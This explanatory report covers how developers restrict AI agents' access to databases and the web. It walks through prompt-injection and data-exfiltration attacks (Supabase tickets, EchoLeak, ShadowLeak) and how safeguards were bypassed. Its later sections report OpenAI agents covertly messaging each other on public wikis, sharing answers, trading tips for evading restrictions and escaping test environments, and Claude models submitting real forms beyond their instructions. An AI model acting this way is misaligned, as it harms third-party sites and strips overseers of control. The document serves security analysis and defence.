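Anthropic's reference connector for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, applied the read-only rule in the connector itself. It ran each of the model's queries inside a read-only transaction, during which PostgreSQL rejects writes. A plain command to delete every table failed. But according to Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), the connector passed the model's text to PostgreSQL unchanged, so the text could include a command that ended the transaction early and allowed writes again. Datadog deleted all the tables this way in a demonstration.

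To exploit this, an attacker only had to get the agent to pass on a suitable request. In Datadog's example, someone types the request into a company's chatbot and presents it as preparation for a database migration. A model might conceivably trigger the flaw without an attacker, since ordinary database scripts often open and close transactions.

Account permissions would still have protected the data, because PostgreSQL checks them whether or not a transaction is open. If the connector had logged in with an account that could only read the tables, the query could still have ended the read-only transaction, but it could not have deleted anything. Barring a flaw in PostgreSQL itself, nothing the model writes can give the account a permission that the administrator withheld.

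Datadog recommends a restricted account in any case, but describes one problem that such an account doesn't solve. The connector reused the same database connection for different users, so settings changed by one user could affect the next. An attacker could set the query time limit to one millisecond, making other users' queries fail until the connector opened a new connection. Stored data wouldn't change, but the refund shop's clerks couldn't look up orders until then. The repaired version opens a new connection for every call and accepts only one statement at a time.

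The repair took a long time to reach users. Anthropic released the connector on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported the flaw eight days later. Datadog Security Labs found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. Anthropic corrected its source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but left the flaw in the package that people install, which still had about 21,000 downloads a week in August. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but some operators were presumably still relying on a restriction that didn't work.

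Developers have since made similar mistakes in other connectors. The security firm Rapid7 lists a 2026 flaw in the default read-only mode of Amazon's PostgreSQL connector. An attacker might be able to use a crafted query to run commands on the computer that hosts the database. Amazon has fixed the flaw in a newer version. The news site Forkast advises operators of another connector, Postgres MCP Pro, to use a database account with fewer privileges rather than rely on the connector's restricted mode as a security boundary. Even an account that can't change any table may still have the right to read files on the database server.

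A connector's filter has to recognise every way a large query language can change data, including ways added in later versions. An administrator can instead create an account with no rights and let it read only certain tables. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what a system allows. The filters try to list what is forbidden, which probably explains why they keep failing. They can still be useful for catching ordinary mistakes early, provided the operator has also restricted the account.

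### The Supabase support ticket

Supabase's read-only mode relies mainly on account permissions. According to Supabase, the mode runs all queries as a PostgreSQL user that can only read. The mode also disables eleven other tools that make changes, such as the one that deploys new code. Supabase recommends using it by default, but an operator must turn it on by adding a setting to the connector's web address. Anyone who can edit the client's configuration, possibly including the agent, can remove that setting.

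A demonstration from 2025 by General Analysis, a security firm, shows what the mode prevents. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes how it works:

1. An attacker files a support ticket with a company that keeps its tickets in a Supabase database. The ticket contains instructions for an AI agent to read a private table of tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message.
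2. A developer at the company asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets, and the agent reads the planted one.
3. The agent follows the instructions and reads the tokens. Its account bypasses the rules that normally limit which rows a user can see.
4. The agent inserts the tokens into the ticket as a message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads them.

Read-only mode blocks step 4 because the account can't insert anything, so step 5 yields nothing. The agent would still read the ticket and might still follow it, so the tokens could end up in the model's input and on the developer's screen. They stay inside the company only as long as the agent has no other way to send them out. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a means of sending data out. Most such attacks need a user to combine several connectors,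 but Supabase's connector provided all three by itself. Read-only mode removes the means of sending data out, but a developer might restore it by adding an email connector, and in some products an agent can leak data without any write tool.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that nobody has reported a leak of customer data through MCP, but concedes that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode. Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and had tried using a second model to detect dangerous content. Both measures lowered the risk but did not eliminate it.

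Supabase also recommends that users keep approving each tool call manually, which most clients require by default, but it expects users to tire of doing so. In the demonstration, the developer had asked for a list of tickets, so anyone still reading the approval requests should have found it odd to see one to read the token table and then another to insert a row.

Account permissions could have prevented the agent from reading the tokens, as well as the insertion. An agent that lists support tickets doesn't need the token table, so an administrator could give it an account that can't read that table. Step 3 would then have failed, and the agent would have had no tokens to leak by any route. The administrator would have to decide, table by table, what the agent needs to see, which takes more work than switching on a read-only mode.

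### A separate copy of the data

Supabase's main advice is to give an agent a development database or an anonymised copy, and never to connect it directly to production data. The agent can then write freely, since nobody depends on the copy, and good anonymisation leaves little private data to leak. This is clearly the best arrangement for a developer trying out a new feature. It suits the refund shop less well, because the assistant needs a particular customer's order from today. A replica, a copy that the database software updates continuously, would contain that order, but also the same private data as the original.

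Supabase admits that many people who build software with AI develop directly on the production database. For them, a restricted account is much quicker to set up than a separate development environment, and it at least prevents the agent from changing live data.

Giving an agent a copy of a database protects the original only if the agent has no way to change the original. At PocketOS, a forgotten token gave the agent that access. Supabase's connector can also provide it, through a tool that merges changes from a development branch into production. The tool is on by default for customers whose plan includes branches, so an agent that works on a branch and can call it has write access to production. Read-only mode disables the merge tool, but it also prevents the agent from writing to the branch. To let the agent write freely on a branch while protecting production, an operator has to limit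 the connector to that branch's database, turn off the branching tools, and have a person do the merging.

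## Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025: an assistant that only reads can leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it to summarise recent emails or find out how a project is going, it searches the emails and files that the employee has permission to read and writes an answer. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, discovered that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee one email, even if the employee didn't click on anything. The attack worked even though Copilot couldn't send email by itself.

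Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025), Microsoft made its first repairs in April and completed them in May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June, when Microsoft published advisory CVE-2025-32711 and Goldman (2025) reported the discovery in Fortune.

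Apparently no customer was harmed. According to The Decoder, Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had affected nobody, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that no attacker had exploited it. Customers could hardly have checked Microsoft's claims, because a victim would have seen at most a broken image in one of Copilot's answers.

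Security teams rate flaws from 0 to 10 on a common scale called CVSS. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Each score combines separate grades for lost secrecy, unauthorised changes and lost service. Microsoft graded lost secrecy high, unauthorised changes low and lost service none, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). The database graded lost secrecy high and the other two none, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component, which explains most of the gap between the scores. In both assessments, the flaw rated high almost entirely because of what it could reveal.

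### How displaying an answer sent a message

Copilot relies on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the organisation's documents for passages related to an employee's question and adds them to the model's prompt. The search also covers email from outside the organisation, so one question can retrieve both a stranger's email and a confidential file. If the email contains a prompt injection, the model may follow its instructions while the confidential file is also in the prompt.

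The attacker instructed Copilot to put private details into a web address. When a browser opens a page or loads an image, it sends the site the whole address, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If an image's address ends in a customer's name, the site's owner can learn that name from the request for the image, even if no such image exists.

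In EchoLeak, the model wrote an answer containing an image whose address pointed to the attacker's server and included the stolen details. Outlook or Teams tried to load the image as soon as it displayed the answer, which sent the details to the server, where the attacker could read them in the log. The attacker's email also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer gave no hint of what had caused the leak.

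Aim Labs had to get past three Microsoft safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at the assistant, but the researchers phrased theirs as an ordinary request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The program that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that fetches web addresses to make previews, and the service fetched the attacker's address too. The Teams service was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The employee's program had no permission to contact the attacker's server, but the service did, and it used that permission to carry out a request written by an outsider.

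An administrator checking Copilot's tools would have found that it could read the employee's emails and files but could not send them anywhere. Other software sent the data after the model had finished. To find out whether an assistant can send data out, an operator therefore has to follow its answer through every program that processes it.

This also undermines the clerk's check on drafts in the refund shop. If the clerk's screen loads images automatically, the data leaves before the clerk can review the draft. So d, the share of errors that readers catch in time, is zero for this type of error, however careful the readers are.

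EchoLeak could expose confidential data, which read-only access doesn't prevent. The attack didn't change any emails or files, so a victim would have had nothing to restore. As with Supabase's token table, tighter read permissions can limit a leak, but an assistant that can search only one project's folder can answer fewer questions.

Keeping outside email away from private files would have blocked the attack earlier. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text and instructing the model never to follow commands in it, but this still depends on the model obeying. They also say that Microsoft's patches reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of external communications. That is a stronger measure, but an assistant that ignores outside email is of little use to someone who deals with customers.

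### Other ways out

Chat programs can leak data in the same way. Slack and Telegram fetch a linked page to show a preview, so a link in an assistant's message can deliver data before anyone clicks it. Willison (2024) described this risk in Slack and passed on a remedy from the security researcher Johann Rehberger: turning off previews for the messages an app posts. PromptArmor, a security company, has since tested combinations of agents and messaging apps, and reports that the agent OpenClaw is exposed by default on Telegram.

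An agent that browses the web can load the address itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. When a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail, an email with hidden instructions could get it to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time they tested it. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might not have seen it. Because the address contained the data, the agent leaked it just by opening a web page, which looks like a read.

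Goldman's article calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, which is true at most under a narrow definition of "agent". Rehberger reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023, according to his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He also reported the problem in Bing Chat, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2023 by generally preventing images from loading. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

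Researchers found other ways to make Copilot leak data before and after EchoLeak, and Microsoft dealt with each flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email got Copilot to collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. In June 2026, a year after EchoLeak became public, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak. According to The Next Web, one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have given an attacker emails, calendar entries and files. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 6.5 this time and the National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

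### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta", which also described the Supabase attack, is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts any tool that can make a web request as a way to communicate outward, whether it calls another service, loads an image or gives the user a link to click. Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta before the repair.

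Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely because he doesn't trust attempts to detect malicious text, which an attacker can phrase in endless ways. He considers a product that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. He is right that detection can't be the only protection for a mailbox that anyone can send email to, but he may be too harsh on it as an extra layer, since blocking most attacks still reduces the number of victims.

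Willison observes that vendors usually respond to such attacks by blocking the route by which data leaves. This is the obvious choice for Copilot, because an office assistant without private data would be nearly useless and most office jobs involve outside email, while few employees would miss remote images in their answers. But a vendor can do this only within its own product, and a user can open a new route by adding another company's connector.

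### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October, turns a similar idea into a design rule. Meta credits Willison's trifecta and a policy from Chromium, the open-source browser project. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate externally.

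An agent may have at most two of these properties in one session, which lasts as long as the model keeps the same context. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the operator needs another reliable check. The trifecta covers only data theft, but property C also includes making changes, so Meta's rule applies to a planted command to delete a database.

Meta illustrates the options with an email assistant. If the assistant lacks A, it reads messages only from trusted senders. If it lacks B, it works in a test environment with no sensitive data. If it lacks C, it can send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The table applies the rule to Copilot and some other systems.

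| System | A: untrusted input | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: changes or outward communication | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, judged only by its tools | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot before the repair, including the software that displayed its answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A similar assistant whose answers appear as plain text and load nothing | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
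| Deep Research connected to Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PocketOS's coding agent | None reported | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

Copilot's two rows differ only because the second includes an unintended route, which Microsoft had tried to close with its link filter and approved domains. A designer can use the Rule of Two to decide which property to remove, but someone still has to test whether it is gone. One of Meta's examples, a travel assistant, has nearly the restriction Copilot needed. It may visit only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. A similar limit on the images in Copilot's answers would have blocked the attacker's address, which the model had put together from private data.

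Even an assistant that can't automatically send data out can pass on false information from a malicious email. It might give an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier. Meta counts misinformation in an answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, which is less reasonable when the answer is used to pay a supplier than when it is a holiday tip.

A person can also send the data out without noticing. Suppose the refund shop's assistant drafts replies for clerks to send, and a customer's complaint contains an instruction to include another customer's address. The rule allows this because a clerk approves each reply. The shop depends on the clerk noticing one extra line, and Meta warns that users may confirm without checking.

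PocketOS's agent apparently satisfied the Rule of Two when it deleted the production database. It had access to sensitive systems and could change them, but nobody has reported that an attacker's text was involved. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Read-only credentials would have prevented the deletion but not EchoLeak. Removing Copilot's route for sending data out would have stopped EchoLeak, but that restriction doesn't protect a database from changes. An operator who wants to prevent both kinds of harm needs both restrictions.

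The rule also lets an agent change its permissions partway through a session. It can start on the open web without private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it gets access to internal systems. The refund shop's assistant could look up a courier's current delays this way, then open the customer's order with no web connection. The lookup has to come first, because if the assistant had already opened the order, its web requests could contain the customer's details.

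### OpenAI's check on web addresses

Users often want private files and live web pages in the same conversation, so removing access to either would make ChatGPT less useful to them. OpenAI's link check, which it described in January 2026, instead restricts which addresses the system loads automatically.

OpenAI checks the exact address against an index of public addresses, collected by a crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. If not, the system directs the agent to try another website or warns the user that the address may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI also considered a list of trusted websites but found it inadequate, because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

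The check works because an address the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. An address made up to carry those secrets would almost certainly be missing from the index, even if it used a trusted domain. Such a check would probably have stopped EchoLeak at its last step, where Microsoft's list of approved domains failed.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why the company doesn't rely on recognising malicious text. The most effective attacks now resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and filters usually miss them. In one 2025 example, an email written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring worked in 50% of tests. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and the address check is meant to stop the rest. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker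 who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it caps refunds, a limit much like the shop's $500 ceiling.

The check mainly hinders access to new and obscure pages. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index, and a personal parcel-tracking link probably never will be. The user can still open such a page after a warning, but this is less convenient and gives the user a chance to make the wrong choice.

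Small leaks remain possible because, as Rehberger points out, the choice of which public page to visit can reveal information. If an attacker owns two indexed pages and gets the agent to open one for "yes" and the other for "no", the attacker learns the answer to a question about the user's private data, and can learn more from further visits. Rehberger suggests storing each response for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would make a long leak harder.

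Rehberger also doubts that every development team at OpenAI will apply the check. An earlier version, introduced in December 2023, was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps. He still calls the new check a significant improvement.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle especially sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research, the agent mode and file downloads, and restricts images in answers. OpenAI enforces these limits in its software, so they hold even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

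The mode blocks both the image route used in EchoLeak and the browsing route used in ShadowLeak. It also addresses Rehberger's remaining objection for browsing, because a website's owner can't see which stored copy ChatGPT reads.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode. That seems fair for someone planning a holiday, but a lawyer reviewing a confidential merger may well prefer to do without live browsing.

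Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any write actions that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, and administrators have to choose which to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes reading from a trusted app as safer than writing to it, because a read creates no side effect that an attacker might see. It advises administrators to allow writes only if they are confident that nobody untrusted can see the result. It advises against even reading from untrusted apps, which is sensible because whoever runs an app receives the text of every request to it.

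The mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users of the personal version can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes the restrictions less inconvenient, but an attacker could presumably try to persuade a user to do this.

### Searching stored pages

Some organisations can restrict ChatGPT to stored web pages without using the rest of Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting that makes ChatGPT search OpenAI's own index and cache instead of the live web. This limits what reaches outside search providers and websites during a search. By itself, the setting doesn't control which apps and connectors are available, so an agent that can access a mailbox and send messages could still leak data through them.

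Relying on stored pages closes a route for leaks, but it makes ordinary mistakes more likely because the pages can be old or missing. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page by a given time. Its crawler can't collect pages from sites that block it, and pages that require a login or depend heavily on scripts may be incomplete or absent. Users can upload or paste the text of a page ChatGPT can't find, but they may not realize that a stored copy is out of date, since the results may not show when OpenAI saved it. Suppose the refund shop's assistant checks whether a manufacturer has recalled a pair of shoes. If OpenAI saved the page the day before the recall, the assistant may recommend refusing a refund that the customer is due.

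For this reason OpenAI recommends stored pages for research on stable subjects and live search for the latest information, if the organisation permits it. For example, a shop could let the assistant look up general product details in stored pages and have a clerk check recalls on the manufacturer's site.

OpenAI also warns that stored pages can contain inaccurate information or malicious instructions. An attacker can publish a page and wait for the crawler to save a copy. If that page is a forged returns policy, the assistant may base its recommendation on it without sending any requests outside OpenAI's network, and the clerk will have to spot the forgery.

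## OpenAI's agents on the live web, 2026: when a read request changes a site

In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing left thousands of messages for one another on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. OpenAI had apparently given them read-only access to the web, intended to let them fetch pages to answer research questions but not post anything. They were able to post anyway because some sites let a visitor make changes just by requesting a page.

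OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the arrangement. Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the researchers who found the messages inferred it. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) draws a similar conclusion from what the agents wrote. He thinks all their traffic went through a proxy, a program that relays web requests, and that the proxy allowed only page requests unless the destination was on a short list of approved domains.

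### What a "safe" request is

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to communicate, gives every request a method. A browser uses GET to fetch a page whenever someone follows an ordinary link. POST is for sending data to the site, such as a completed order form. RFC 9110, the standard that defines these methods, classes GET as "safe", meaning that it is essentially for reading and that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server.

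This convention works only if site owners follow it. The standard requires them to make sure that a page request can't trigger an action such as a deletion, partly because search engines and other programs open links automatically. But the site's software determines what a request does, and the requester can't correct that software or, usually, even inspect it. For example, some old wiki software accepts edits through ordinary page requests.

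An assistant can get into trouble this way without bad intent. Suppose a customer of the refund shop forwards a courier's email containing a link for cancelling a parcel collection. The link should open a page with a button to confirm the cancellation, but on a badly built site, opening the link would cancel the collection immediately. If the assistant opened the link just to read the page, the courier would not collect the parcel.

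Under RFC 9110, a requester isn't accountable for side effects it didn't ask for, which seems fair to the shop's assistant. That rule doesn't excuse OpenAI's agents, which, on Willison's reading, deliberately searched for wikis with this flaw. The convention works tolerably well for browsers and search engines, which gain nothing from a site that breaks it, but it offers much less protection against an agent that benefits from finding such sites.

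If Willison is right about the proxy, OpenAI had enforced its rule outside the model, not just in a prompt. But the proxy could check only what kind of request an agent sent. OpenAI couldn't withhold write permission from an account, as a database administrator can, because it doesn't manage accounts on other people's websites. DseWiki had no reason to refuse the edits either, since it invites the public to make them.

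### The messages on DseWiki

DseWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May, according to Willison's timeline, and made their first successful edit on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed their messages on 2 June and started cleaning up. From 16 to 22 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, or roughly one every 47 seconds. They also made backup copies of pages they expected the moderator to delete.

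On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the wiki as a person would. The editing stopped the next day, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

The agents were doing timed tasks that required looking up facts on the web over several rounds, and they used the wiki to share answers and source links. Willison suggests that they did this to finish in time. Some also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. The sharing of answers harmed OpenAI too, because developers learn little about how well an agent can do research when the agent copies an answer from a wiki page.

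Unlike the attacker in EchoLeak, OpenAI's agents needed no server of their own, because the wiki stored each message and showed it to every agent that visited later. An agent needs only read access to a site to pick up messages, so one flaw that lets an agent write there turns the site into a channel between agents that their developers may have assumed were working separately.

A group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, discovered the edits in late August and published a report on 4 September. They had reason to suspect OpenAI, since about 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and many of the agents had given themselves names like "OpenAIResearcher". On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged the incident and said it hadn't disclosed it publicly.

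News reports give different totals because they count different things. Reuters' first article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter), gives more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and roughly 18,000 on all the sites in the researchers' report, so about 1,000 were on other sites. The two DseWiki figures are compatible, since 17,000 is more than 15,000, but nobody explains why Reuters chose the lower one. By any of these counts, most of the activity took place in the single week in June.

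### What it cost the site's owner

Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other wikis that the agents used, said DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up. He told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. He held the people and organisations behind the agents responsible rather than the agents themselves, which he said were doing what they had been created to do.

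This loss is small compared with PocketOS's. A wiki keeps old versions of its pages, so a moderator can remove unwanted edits, and the researchers rebuilt the deleted messages from the edit history. Satter and Seetharaman describe the behaviour as closer to spam than to hacking. The researchers also found attempts to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called these attempted hacking, but OpenAI disputed that description.

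The damage was small mainly because of the agents' goals and the sites they chose. A proxy that lets through every page request would also have let through a request that cancelled an appointment or deleted a customer's account, if a badly built site accepted it. The operator of such a site might have no edit history to restore from. If the refund shop's assistant could open web pages, the damage from its errors would therefore depend partly on how other people had built their sites, and the shop would have no good way to estimate it.

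OpenAI chose the restriction and ran the agents, but the cleanup fell to a volunteer who was in charge of a nearly dormant wiki and had no part in the decision. A company that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on preventing this kind of error.

### What remains unknown

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many sites the agents changed. Within days of the report, several investigators searched for the same usernames and phrases on other sites. Satter and Seetharaman report that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, while Von Arx's group counted 23. A group of volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. The article adds that most of these finds are a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and volunteers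 haven't traced most of the sites to any company. When Axios wrote, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

It is also unclear how the agents settled on DseWiki. Willison guesses that training rewarded agents that happened to use the wiki, so later versions of the model had already learned where to look when they started a task. He would like OpenAI to confirm or deny this. If he is right, wiping an agent's memory between tasks wouldn't have erased this knowledge, because it would have been in the model itself.

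Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI hasn't said when it learned of the edits. The visits on 21 June suggest that some employees knew then, but Reuters' sources say only that officials had known for weeks by early September. OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended) as a research matter to describe in technical publications, and it promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. Nolan found no American law that required disclosure.

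OpenAI's explanation is understandable for odd behaviour inside a laboratory, but much weaker when the behaviour changes somebody else's website. The site's owner has to know about the damage to repair it, and won't find out from a technical paper.

### From live pages to stored ones

In July, OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused the research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and gradually restored them under stricter controls. In August, OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

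One of the changes was to replace the live web with a stored copy when training frontier models, the company's most capable ones. Another incident still occurred on 20 September, when a model in training used a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that finds the network address for a website's name, to reach an outside chatbot. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reproduces a post in which OpenAI describes the model finding a way outside the "offline world" that the company had already built. The stored copy was therefore in use before this incident, although some news reports make it sound like a response.

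OpenAI paused frontier training, strengthened its containment and resumed on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that frontier models would train without live internet access. The models still get web browsers, programming environments and ordinary applications, but these connect only to indexed and saved web material. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the limit will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI didn't say what those safeguards would have to achieve, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to lifting the limit.

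Anthropic had taken a similar step two weeks earlier, on 9 October, when it extended an existing restriction on live internet access to all its internal evaluations. A review had found that its Claude models had acted on real websites in unintended ways. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In the most serious case, a model ran commands on a university's server after a public analysis tool returned an error. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal.

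Several of the cases involved ordinary forms, which are harder to dismiss as the work of a cunning agent. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes three of them:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to fill in a form and stop before the final submission. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.
- An unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form.
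- Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip about a person that someone had supposedly seen near the scene. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police department's system flagged it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, a delay the department called unacceptable. The list of forbidden actions covered logins and personal details but not tip lines.

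### Why a stored copy prevents these effects

When an agent opens a page in a stored copy of the web, the developer's own computers answer the request. The original site never receives it, so the request can't change anything there. The courier's faulty cancellation link would return an old page or an error, and the collection would go ahead. A police form would not reach the police, whether the agent submitted it by mistake or on purpose.

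A stored copy protects sites whether or not they follow the convention that GET requests change nothing, so no one has to work out in advance which requests are harmless. A proxy that allows only GET requests relies on millions of site owners to follow that convention. Like a separate copy of a database, a stored copy fails if the agent finds a route to the original, as the model did on 20 September.

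OpenAI's link check for ChatGPT is a less drastic measure that might have stopped many of the wiki edits, because its index of public addresses is very unlikely to contain an address made up to deliver a new message. But the check would also block a good deal of legitimate research. Some of the agents' questions were about obscure population statistics, and statistics sites often create a new address for each combination of place, year and subject. The check would also let the agent open the courier's cancellation link if a crawler had already indexed it.

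Anthropic has also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour, and says the updated tools blocked every case it had reported. That is a reasonable first test, but the developers already knew those cases and almost certainly designed for them, so the result is little evidence that the tools would block unsafe behaviour in a form they didn't expect.

### What a stored copy costs

A stored copy doesn't include pages that nobody saved, a limit that Search Engine Roundtable also notes for ChatGPT's offline search. Outdated pages are less of a problem for training than for a clerk checking a product recall, because a developer can write questions whose answers are in the copy. OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation".

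Some evaluations do need a live connection. Anthropic has discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline, losing some ways to compare its models with other companies'. OpenAI considers a live connection useful for teaching models to browse, according to the Indian news agency IANS. Real sites change during use, reject forms for no obvious reason or log visitors out halfway through. Developers can imitate some of this offline, but probably not all. Several of Anthropic's cases began when something on the live web didn't work as expected.

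The policy is also limited to training. Agents that run on OpenAI's models, such as Dots, browse the web and use applications on a user's behalf, so site owners still receive requests from them. A shopping agent restricted to stored pages, for example, couldn't buy anything. Offline training may also leave a gap in the evidence, because a model might not encounter a real, badly built website until after its release. Developers could narrow this gap by adding faulty sites and tempting forms to the offline copy, where a wrong click harms nobody, and recording what the agents do.

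### Why OpenAI keeps some connections

According to OpenAI, completely isolating its training computers isn't feasible at present because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is using a system). These connections help people supervise the training. Without logs, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the model that reached the chatbot.

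In *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that physically separating data centres from the internet would add enough security to justify the expense, because research teams would have to be stationed at sites around the world. He may be right about the cost, but his doubt concerns the most extreme form of isolation. A company can remove most of its outside connections without moving its researchers to its data centres.

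An agent could escape through any connection that remains. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its training systems, and they found flaws in almost every service it had kept. These flaws gave the agents limited forms of internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines, the software enclosures that separate an agent from the computer it runs on, and found hidden ways to communicate between machines. OpenAI repaired the flaws or reported them to the software's makers.

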